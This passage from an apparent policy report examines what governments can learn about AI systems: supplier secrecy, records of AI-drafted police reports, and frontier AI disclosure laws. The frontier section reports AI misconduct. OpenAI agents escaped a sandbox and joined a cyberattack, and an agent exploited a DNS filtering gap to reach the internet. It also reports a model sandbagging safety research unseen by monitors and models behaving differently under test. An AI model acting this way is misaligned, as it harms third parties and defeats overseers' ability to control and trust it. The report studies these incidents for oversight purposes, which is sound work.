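In this case the secrecy served the FBI, another public body. The condition was in Harris's licence, but the FBI controlled what police could reveal, so a reform aimed only at companies' trade secrets would have left the agreements in place. Harris's successor later stopped selling the devices to local police, and some forces turned to another supplier. In 2021 the ACLU had to file a new request to find out what agreements the FBI had made since.

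### What can an AI supplier see?

Suppliers can also not get information they need from the government. This matters when an AI company limits how a government may use its model, because the company may have no way to check whether the government complies.

Since March 2025 the US Defense Department has used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that these limits were "purely contractual". Anthropic can't see the department's prompts or the risk scores Claude Gov records for them, and it can't alter or shut down a model after delivery. On the ordinary commercial version, by contrast, safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and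 sometimes intervene.

Anthropic therefore depends on what customers and intermediaries tell it. When a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, the company learned of the problem and fixed it with the agency and outside partners. An Anthropic executive also commented to a software supplier about the use of Claude in a military operation. The comment reached the department through the supplier. The department took it as questioning whether the use was proper, and it became part of the government's case against the company. The government's record doesn't establish whether the executive was worried about law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later confirmed that the company had no objection.

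That case arose from a contract negotiation. In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In February and March 2026 the government designated the company a supply chain risk. A four-page memo by Emil Michael, a senior department official, warned that Anthropic might disable or change the model during an operation.

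The courts have reached opposite results. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. By then government lawyers had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to models in use. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld, by two to one, a separate designation under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design", quoted in Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the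 hearing in May. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by 20 November, according to Morse (2026), *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*.

The rulings differ more on the outcome than on the facts. A company with no access to a delivered model can still shape the next one before delivery, and the government doesn't watch the training. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military when it reserves control over lawful uses of a vital system. That is a fair reason to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed the department may do, but a weaker reason to suspect sabotage. The department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before use, and Lin noted that the government's record contained no explanation of why such tests would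 miss hidden biases.

The most important finding for oversight is that Anthropic can see little of how the department uses its AI. Amodei said in February that the company had never objected to any particular military operation, but because it can observe so little, that is weak evidence that the department kept to the limits. Written limits still have some value, because government lawyers must take them into account and a whistleblower can cite them, but enforcing them depends on people inside the government.

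An inspector general or a congressional committee with security clearance is better placed than Anthropic to review classified prompts, and could start by asking for the risk scores. Letting Anthropic read the prompts would be unwise because the government has good reasons to keep military plans from a private company, and a supplier that could watch and halt operations would pose the danger that Michael's memo described.

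### Secrecy that still allows an audit

Suppliers have some good reasons for confidentiality. A rival with the fraud tool's code could copy years of work, and a dishonest claimant who knew the exact scoring rules could write a claim to avoid suspicion. Detailed technical information can also help hackers. These reasons apply to the code and the scoring rules, but hardly to the number of honest people the tool has flagged.

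An auditor can often learn what matters without seeing the code. Suppose she runs 1,000 old claims through the fraud tool twice, changing only whether the claimant is a lone parent. If the tool flags 90 claims with the lone-parent answer and 40 without it, household type affects the score. She can publish both numbers without revealing the supplier's code. The test doesn't show whether the tool also picks out lone parents from their rent or working hours, so she should compare the results of real reviews as well. The contract must allow her to run such tests and report the results, which some software licences forbid.

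Other questions, such as where the training data came from, do require confidential documents. Bunnell proposes that states or cities create an Algorithmic Transparency Commission, an independent agency to oversee the algorithms that public bodies use. A small town with no data scientists could then rely on the commission's expertise instead of negotiating alone. The commission would need well-paid experts and, as Bunnell recognises, protection from capture by the industry it oversees.

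The Post Office knew the crucial facts about Horizon and kept them from others, as the police did with cell-site simulators. A contract should therefore let the national auditor or regulator, as well as the customer, audit the system directly. No confidentiality clause should limit what an agency tells a court. The contract should also require logs that the supplier can't edit, notice of new AI features, and the same duties for every subcontractor.

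Some suppliers will charge more for these terms or decline to bid, and a small agency may have to accept whatever the supplier offers. A large buyer has more power to set terms. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in a memo that every Defense Department contract for AI services include the words "any lawful use", and he could have required audit rights in the same memo.

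## How do records laws limit what can be found out?

A contract can give an agency the right to a supplier's information, but nobody can use that information years later unless someone recorded and kept it. Records law deals with this through three separate duties. Officials may have to record what they did, their agency may have to keep the record for a set time, and the agency may have to disclose it to people who ask.

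A gap in any one of the duties to create, keep and disclose records can leave an MP without an answer. Suppose an MP asks a benefits agency how many households lost payments after its fraud tool flagged them. If caseworkers never note that a score triggered a review, the agency can truthfully reply that it has no such figure. It will give the same reply if caseworkers do note it but the software deletes scores after 90 days and the MP asks a year later. If the scores still exist, the agency may claim an exemption and refuse to answer.

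Gaps in disclosure hinder official overseers least. The US Freedom of Information Act states that its exemptions do not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress, and national auditors usually have their own powers to demand documents. But overseers cannot obtain records that don't exist. In *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee* (1980), the US Supreme Court held that the Act does not require agencies to create or retain documents. Henry Kissinger had moved transcripts of his telephone calls from the State Department to the Library of Congress before a group of journalists requested them. Under the Act, the department was not withholding the transcripts, because it no longer had them, whether or not Kissinger had been entitled to move them.

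### Whose records are they?

The US Freedom of Information Act covers only "agency records". In *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the agency must have created or obtained the document and must control it when the request arrives. The Justice Department therefore had to give a publisher its copies of court decisions in tax cases, even though the courts had copies too.

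In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the court held that data the government had a right to obtain, but had never obtained, were not agency records. Doctors had asked the government for the raw data from a long, grant-funded study of diabetes treatments because they doubted its finding that a common drug was linked to deaths from heart disease. Congress later opened up some research data produced with federal grants, but the principle still matters for AI. If a supplier has tested its fraud tool on lone parents and the agency has a contractual right to the results, a citizen still can't get them from the agency until someone there asks for a copy, which gives an official who expects bad results a reason not to ask.

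A 2007 amendment extended the Act to information that a government contractor maintains for an agency "for the purposes of records management". This stops an agency from putting its files outside the Act by paying a company to store them. The amendment does not obviously cover records of tests that a supplier ran for its own purposes.

Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 makes a similar distinction. It covers information that an authority holds or that someone else holds on its behalf. The Act therefore covers an agency's claim scores even if they are stored on a supplier's servers, but it doesn't cover the supplier's research into its next product. A contract that requires the supplier to test the tool for the agency would strengthen the case that the supplier holds the results on the agency's behalf.

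An agency that has a supplier's document may still be able to refuse to release it. The US Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information obtained from others. For decades, courts generally required agencies to show that releasing information a company had been compelled to provide was likely to cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped the harm requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case that began when a South Dakota newspaper asked how much money each shop took in food stamps. Information now counts as confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it with an assurance of privacy. However, a 2016 amendment lets agencies withhold information only if they foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects, and courts have disagreed about how much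 of the old test this restores.

The British exemption is harder to use than the American one because the authority must show that disclosure would harm, or would be likely to harm, someone's commercial interests, and must then weigh that harm against the public interest. A supplier that keeps its error rates private but can't show that it would lose business by publishing them therefore has a stronger case for withholding them under American law than under British law.

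Trade secrecy shouldn't hide the most important figures about the fraud tool. The American exemption covers information the government obtained from others, and a count of the honest people investigated would come from the agency's own caseworkers. But a records request can obtain that count only if the agency made it. When Brauneis and Goodman sent their 42 requests about predictive algorithms, missing records were a bigger obstacle than trade secrecy.

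### Are prompts and drafts records?

In March 2025 New Scientist published questions that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had put to ChatGPT in his official role. He had asked it why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. His department released the exchanges after the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker made a freedom of information request. This shows that a department can treat a minister's prompts, and the chatbot's answers, as official information. But the request succeeded only because the chat history still existed. In Britain, deleting information to block an existing request is an offence, but the Freedom of Information Act doesn't require a minister to save every chat.

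American federal records rules are older than chatbots and may not require agencies to keep the drafts that chatbots write. Under National Archives and Records Administration regulations, a working draft is a record if its author passed it to other employees for official purposes and it contains unique information that helps explain a decision. An AI draft that only one official saw may fail this test, even if she copied most of it into the decision. The archive's general schedule also lets agencies destroy intermediate material once they have the final version and no longer need the rest. These rules make sense for a typist's first attempt at a letter, but less sense when software wrote the first draft and a person signed the final version, because the differences between the two may be the only evidence of what the person checked.

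### What Draft One kept and what it threw away

The best-documented example of this problem is Draft One, a product that writes police reports. It is made by Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police. The software transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, and a version of ChatGPT turns the transcript into a narrative, with bracketed gaps for details that nobody said. The officer edits the text, signs a statement that it is accurate, and copies it into the police report.

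In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes AI-written police reports, published an investigation based on user manuals and police records. The EFF found that Draft One, software that drafts these reports, did not save its first draft or any later version. The draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not which words came from the software.

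Axon had chosen not to store the original draft. A senior product manager told an audience that this was because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. A colleague added that officers who use a word processor don't have to save every draft either. The comparison is unfair because Axon's software, Draft One, writes the first version and the officer signs the last as a witness, so losing the first version also loses the evidence of who wrote what.

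Suppose a police report describes a man making a threatening gesture, which is one of EFF's examples. Draft One works from audio, so it can't detect a gesture. The officer may have added the sentence from memory, or the software may have inferred it from something that was said. The footage might show whether the man made the gesture, if the camera was pointing the right way. But if the officer contradicts the report in court and blames the software, there is no record to prove him wrong.

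Without the software's drafts, an auditor can't tell how many errors the software made and how many the officers corrected. Suppose she listens to the recordings behind 200 police reports and finds 40 errors in the signed versions. The software might have made 400 errors, of which officers corrected 90%, or it might have made 40 that officers never noticed. She therefore can't say whether the police force needs better software or needs to stop officers from signing reports without reading them.

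Some police forces couldn't find the reports that AI had helped to write. According to EFF's guide to requesting these records, police in Lafayette, Indiana, said they had no way to list them. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida found more than 3,000 from about four months. Both used the AI product Draft One, but Palm Beach required officers to end each report with a sentence disclosing its use, so staff could search for the product's name. A police sergeant in Frederick, Colorado, noted that the force could identify these reports while the automatic disclosure was on, but not after the force turned it off.

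This is unusually direct evidence that a rule about records determines what an overseer can count, since the software was the same and a single sentence made the difference. An auditor can't tell from that sentence how accurate the reports were or whom they harmed, but can use it to get a list of reports to sample.

The Frederick case also shows that a supplier can know more about an agency's AI use than the agency does. Axon first told the police that they would have to search each officer's log. It then revealed that it tracked internally which reports used Draft One, and exported the list for them. If a citizen had asked the police for that list a week earlier, the police would have answered correctly that they didn't have one.

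### What California changed

California's SB 524, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is aimed at this gap. Under section 13663 of the California Penal Code, a police report written wholly or partly with AI must name the program and state prominently that AI helped to write it. The officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct. For as long as the agency keeps the official report, it must also keep the first draft and an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which recordings the AI drew on. Utah already required a disclaimer and an accuracy check, according to EFF's review of 2025, but California went further by making agencies keep the draft.

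An early version of the California bill would have made agencies keep every draft. The Peace Officers Research Association of California, which lobbies for police unions, objected that this would burden short-staffed forces and expose them to lawsuits. It welcomed the narrower law, according to KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025). The compromise gives up little, because an auditor who has the first draft and the signed report can see what changed between them, though not the order in which the officer made the changes.

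The law led Axon to change Draft One. While the bill was pending, EFF wrote that Draft One could not comply with it. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes a feature, planned for December 2025, that stores the original draft, and says this feature supports new legislation. The guide also describes a report on Draft One use across an agency, which EFF had not found in the earlier manuals. Axon had told the Frederick police that it would consider something similar, so the law may not be the reason for that report.

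The new feature is off by default to give agencies time to update their policies, so an agency that buys Draft One and doesn't turn the feature on will keep no drafts. Another setting deletes each draft along with the recordings it was based on. If an agency kept recordings for two years and reports for ten, that setting would destroy its drafts eight years too early under California's law. Axon warns agencies with such schedules not to use it.

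A larger gap is that Draft One doesn't save what officers tell it before it writes. Where an agency allows it, officers can type or dictate extra details, which Draft One works into the narrative. The log records only that the officer supplied some. If an officer types that a suspect reached for his waistband and Draft One includes this, the agency keeps the narrative as the AI's first draft, which California's law defines as text produced "solely by artificial intelligence". An auditor who compares the draft with the transcript can see that nobody mentioned a waistband aloud, but she can't tell whether the officer supplied the detail or the software invented it. Agencies can also let officers generate a draft with no recording at all. The saved draft is then a polished version of the officer's own account, and Draft One doesn't keep his original words.

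The law could have closed this gap by requiring agencies to keep the prompts as well. It also appears not to cover officers who type notes into an ordinary chatbot, because its definition covers systems that draft reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. AWAttorneys' *SB 524*, a law firm's summary, also says that the law does not apply to every use of AI.

There is much less evidence that police changed what they do. In October 2025 the Fresno police told KVPR that Draft One already gave them a disclosure and an audit trail, and that they were working with Axon on how to store the first draft. The San Diego Police Department issued an order, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), the day before the law took effect, because the law requires a policy even from agencies that don't use such AI. The order said that the department did not authorise generative AI for writing reports.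 *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports* (McWhinney, 2026) reports that seven months later the department asked suppliers about AI tools to help write reports, and estimated the contract at $500,000 to $3 million. It is too early to know whether the law will produce usable drafts.

Section 13663 does not require agencies to report on their compliance and sets no penalty of its own. As with AI inventories, each agency applies the rule to itself. A state auditor could easily check compliance, because Axon's evidence system logs every change to the retention settings. The auditor could ask each agency when it switched the feature on and compare that date with the date of its first AI-written report of 2026.

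The public will see little of this material because, according to EFF, California exempts police narratives from public disclosure. The retained drafts may help judges, defence lawyers and auditors who can demand them, but a journalist who wants to know how often the software makes mistakes will have to rely on one of those people to publish the answer.

### Does disclosure make officials write less?

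Critics of disclosure laws have long predicted that people may stop creating or keeping records if they expect to hand them over, and Axon's product manager gave a frank example of this. A stronger right to information could then leave overseers knowing less.

In 1976, the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee stopped producing detailed memoranda of its discussions, partly because it feared having to release them early. Staff went on taping the meetings to help them write the minutes, and most members did not realise that transcripts survived. They found out in 1993, and the Federal Reserve then began to publish each meeting's transcript five years after the meeting.

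Researchers have compared how members of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) talked before and after they knew that the public would read their words. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) used software to analyse the language of the meetings and compared newer members, who had more reason to worry about their reputations, with experienced ones. The newer members came better prepared and cited more data, but they also conformed more and engaged less in debate. Hansen and his colleagues thought that, on balance, the better preparation mattered more.

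These studies measure a chilling effect on what people said in meetings that were taped regardless. Most officials, however, can leave less of a record by writing less. In *The Impact of the Freedom of Information Act on Central Government in the UK* (2010), Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover found little sign that officials were doing this. Officials told them that being unable to produce a record could cause more trouble than having to release one. A parliamentary committee that reviewed the British Act in 2012 heard former ministers and senior civil servants warn of a chilling effect, but could not conclude with any certainty that there was one.

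The British evidence relies heavily on what officials say about themselves, and few people volunteer that they avoid writing things down. Those who dislike the Act also have a reason to exaggerate its harm. Researchers can't count documents that nobody wrote, and a thinner file may only mean that busy colleagues settled the matter by telephone. The Act probably does discourage officials from recording politically sensitive discussions, but has only a weak effect on routine work, where staff need the file themselves.

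Much of what overseers need to know about AI is routine, and software can record it even if nobody is willing to write it down. By default, for example, Axon's Draft One will not draft police reports about felonies or arrests. If it blocks an officer who then changes the incident type and tries again, the log shows both attempts, which he would be unlikely to record himself. But somebody has to decide to have the software keep such a log, and a supplier whose customers worry about disclosure may decide against it, as Axon first did with Draft One's drafts. A stronger right to request those drafts would only have given the company another reason not to store them. California instead required the police to keep the drafts whether or not anyone asks to see them.

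## What can governments see inside frontier AI companies?

California can require a police force to keep its AI-written drafts because the force is a public body. But private companies build the most capable AI models, and freedom of information law doesn't give anyone a right to see these companies' files. Governments mostly know only what these frontier developers publish, report or let officials test.

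Since 2024 the European Union and three American states have passed laws that require frontier developers to disclose more. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and substantially amended the following March, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by the law firm Wiley. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but its audits begin a year later.

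| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Risks from models used inside the company | Summary of any assessment | Summary of any assessment | Summary of any assessment | No separate reporting duty |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Annual audit from 2028 | The European Commission can test models |
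| Whistleblower protection | For staff who handle safety risks | None in the act | For staff who handle safety risks | Under the EU's general whistleblower law |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York and Illinois copied many of California's definitions word for word, so gaps in SB 53 now affect what three states learn. This supports the view in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) that California's choices matter well beyond the state.

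### What companies publish

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework describing how it tests for dangerous abilities, what it does when it finds them, and how it decides whether to release a model. With each new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in a system card, a document about tests and safeguards that many developers already issued with new models before the law.

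A government can learn a lot from these documents, but only about tests that the company chose to run. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures, and developers need only explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

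A company that breaks its own framework can be fined, so it matters which document counts as the framework. OpenAI has two that might. In May 2026 it published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. OpenAI (2026) described its older Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. According to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the older document may define catastrophic risk differently. If California can enforce only the newer document, any promise that appears only in the older one is still voluntary.

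Outsiders can sometimes tell when a company has not published a document it promised. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its latest models without risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group could make this accusation because both the commitment and the release were public. It could not have done so for a model that OpenAI used only internally.

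Some governments also test models themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute examines frontier models before release, and publishes reports and testing software. But it relies on companies for access. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that the institute can't demand a model, require changes or block a release, and that nobody has to tell Parliament when a company refuses access. An MP who finds no report on a new model can't tell whether the company refused access or the institute was busy with other work.

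Rost also argues that disclosure works less well for the most capable models, because some recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but can't prove that it lacks one. The developer may not know either. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that one of the company's models did worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it. Still, as with the fraud tool, governments often lack much simpler facts that ordinary company records could supply, such as which tests a company skipped or whether a model in training reached the internet.

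### Can a company avoid a duty by not testing?

SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services "a summary of any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. New York and Illinois use the same wording.

Suppose two companies let their staff use a new model for six months without testing whether it tries to get around their controls. The first company promised in its framework to run such a test before wide internal use, while the second promised only to consider one "where appropriate". Neither has any test results to send to California. The state could fine the first company for breaking its framework if the attorney general found out, but the second has probably complied with the law.

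The second company couldn't have left the subject out, because its framework must describe how it assesses and manages risks from internal use. Its vague promise is also public, so critics can compare it with what rivals promise. But the vaguer promise is legally safer, and a company that doesn't test also avoids dealing with the results. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that counts as a large developer, so the threat of one may not change the second company's mind.

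The European Union gives developers less room to avoid testing. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model, even if it never promised to, and must include adversarial tests in which people try to make the model misbehave. The European Commission can demand documents, and can evaluate a model itself if they aren't enough. It has had these enforcement powers only since August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how it will use them. Developers still design most of the tests and report the results.

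New York could narrow the gap without a new law. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, creates an office within the state's financial regulator and lets it make rules, including extra reporting requirements. The office could require every large developer to state each quarter which internally used models it had assessed and which it hadn't, so the second company would have to report that it had assessed none.

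### Models that only staff use

A company can use a model for months before the public hears of it. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January, its engineers begin using it for research in February, and customers get it in September. California requires the developer to publish a report on the model when it "deploys" it, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. The report is therefore not due until September, although the engineers may have given the model access to the company's code and computers seven months earlier.

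Until then, the summaries of internal-use assessments are California's main regular source of information. The company sends them every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that it chooses itself. In New York, the new office must agree to any different schedule. Only officials who need to know can see the summaries, and all three states exempt them from public records requests.

The summaries may not cover models that are still in training. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as arising from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", but requires summaries only for risks from "internal use". Because the law lists development and use separately, a company could argue that training a model isn't using it. That would be unfortunate, because a model in training can already take actions on a computer instead of just answering questions.

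The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A model that only the developer's staff use may therefore fall outside the Act's duties, however capable it is. The Act's stronger testing requirements help governments most with models that are on sale or about to be.

American states may also see little of what the federal government does with these models. SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. A state emergency office is therefore unlikely to learn much about a system like Claude Gov, whose military use is largely hidden even from its maker.

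### Incidents that nobody has to report

In July 2026 thousands of OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox, a closed computer environment where the company tests unreleased models. Hundreds of them joined a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI discovered this on 20 July and stopped it, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI later acknowledged dozens of other incidents, including some that affected government websites in the United States and Australia.

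SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls that a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law requires reports only of a "critical safety incident". A model escaping its developer's control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and so does someone stealing or tampering with the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A cyberattack can also count as harm from a catastrophic risk if it meets the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

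New York and Illinois use the same definition for reporting as California. Their 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, but neither deadline starts unless an incident meets the definition. The EU's reporting duty covers more kinds of incident. Its definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property and serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and the Commission-endorsed code of practice for general-purpose models gives companies five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches.

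When an incident does meet the definition, when the reporting period starts matters nearly as much as how long it lasts. In New York and Illinois, it starts once the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, while in California it starts when the developer discovers the incident. If engineers have strong evidence on 1 March but don't confirm the incident until 11 March, the report would be due on 4 March in New York and Illinois, but the company could argue that its California report isn't due until 26 March. All three states also require a developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours of discovering an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

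A company that monitors its models poorly will discover fewer incidents and so have fewer to report. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had opposed the law before it passed (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту*). It proposed requiring developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. This would help with models that the quarterly summaries may miss, but California would still learn little unless it also widened the definition of what companies must report.

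### What OpenAI told outsiders about its pause

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in late July to improve its security, and announced the pause on 18 August, after it had ended. The public learned of the next pause while it was still going on.

On 20 September an OpenAI agent was in a training run that involved searching for information. It was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web, not the live internet. The agent found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System (DNS), the service that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. On 25 September it published a technical report and announced that it was pausing work on its most capable models.

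OpenAI's statements differed on how much had stopped. Micah Carroll, one of its safety leads, wrote on X that "all inference for our most capable models remains stopped", which would mean that nobody was running them. The technical report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), described a pause in training, evaluation and any use in which the models had access to tools. Under the pause it described, staff might still have been able to put questions to the models. A regulator would want to know which statement was correct in order to establish who could use the models and for what.

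The pause ended on 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The first review is particularly useful for oversight because an auditor or regulator could ask for its dated decision about a model the public hasn't seen.

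OpenAI deserves some credit for describing an embarrassing failure five days after it happened. SB 53 probably didn't require even a confidential report, since the incident apparently hurt nobody and exploiting a filtering gap may not count as deceiving the developer. OpenAI also admitted in the technical report that its safety case, the written argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet.

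But the public account came almost entirely from OpenAI. In a partial exception, Transluce AI, an independent research firm, said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not answered Kahn's questions about this when his article appeared. Outsiders can find such evidence when an agent leaves traces on other people's systems, as it did at Hugging Face. If an agent misbehaves only on its developer's computers, nobody outside the company can raise the alarm.

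The public can't easily find out whether OpenAI also filed a confidential report with California. The Office of Emergency Services is due to publish its first annual report on incidents in January 2027, but the law requires it to combine and anonymise the information. If the office reports that it reviewed three incidents, a legislator won't be able to tell whether the September incident was one of them.

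### Employees, auditors and subpoenas

Employees can tell a government things that a system card is unlikely to mention, such as that the company never ran a test. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

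These protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group. A network engineer who noticed odd DNS traffic from a training run might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would protect her if she reported a breach of SB 53, but she would have to rely on the narrower protection if she reported an alarming event that broke no law. Illinois copied California's definition of covered employees. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* recounts how the state's final law left out the whistleblower protections and outside audits in earlier drafts.

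Illinois is the only state so far to require an outside check of a developer's safety practices. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must get access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The auditor then reports on whether the company substantially complied, any material deviations, and the quality of its internal controls.

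Such an auditor checks whether a company complies with its framework and the law's other transparency duties, not whether its model is safe. She would probably catch the company that promised a test and never ran it, but she would have much less to report about the company that promised only to consider one. She could still criticise that company's internal controls, and she could check practical claims in a framework. If OpenAI's framework included the 35-second halt, for example, she could ask for a halt order and time it.

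The company chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the client happy even if the fee is fixed. Under a draft bill in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", developers would still hire their auditors, but the federal government would license and oversee those auditors, according to DLA Piper (2026). Virginia has told its officials to study a similar system.

Subpoenas are different because the government chooses what to ask. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry it had begun that summer. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Axios reported that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic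 executives later that month and said it had sent similar demands to people at other AI companies.

The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive business practices, so it can compare what a company told customers about safety with the company's files. If a company never ran a test, an official can ask an executive under oath why. The power is less useful for routine oversight because an inquiry usually follows some sign of trouble and can be slow and expensive. Anthropic has warned that this inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

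### How much should stay confidential?

Frontier developers have much the same reasons for secrecy as other suppliers. Rivals could copy their training methods, and attackers could exploit a security gap before the company closes it. Disclosure might also make staff less frank in writing, as critics of freedom of information laws warn. SB 53 lets companies redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Companies must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

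Critics reply that too much still depends on the company's own account. Rost rates accountability under the companies' voluntary commitments as "failing", because the public knows only what the companies choose to disclose and no outside body can make them justify a decision. This is one researcher's rating, and the state laws now provide some enforcement. But the objection still applies where the company decides what to test, which events count as incidents and what to redact.

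The states could also protect confidential information without withholding entire incident reports. California could publish the date of each incident, the part of the definition it met and whether the model was in internal use, and keep the technical details secret. The September pause suggests that this is practical, since OpenAI published the date, the type of task and the nature of the gap within five days.

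There is even less reason to keep information from the regulator. In Illinois, the auditor may read unredacted documents on the company's premises, under rules that can forbid copying or note-taking. The company then redacts her report before sending it to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. They are entitled only to the redacted version, even if they ask for more. Illinois could let a few of their officials read the full report under the same conditions as the auditor.

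## What did financial supervisors learn from what they missed?

Financial supervisors have long been able to enter a firm, demand its records and question its staff under oath, which most overseers of AI cannot do. They still missed some of the largest frauds and losses of recent decades. Governments responded by making firms report their trades, telling banks to list and check their mathematical models, and paying people who report wrongdoing.

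### Madoff and the check that nobody made

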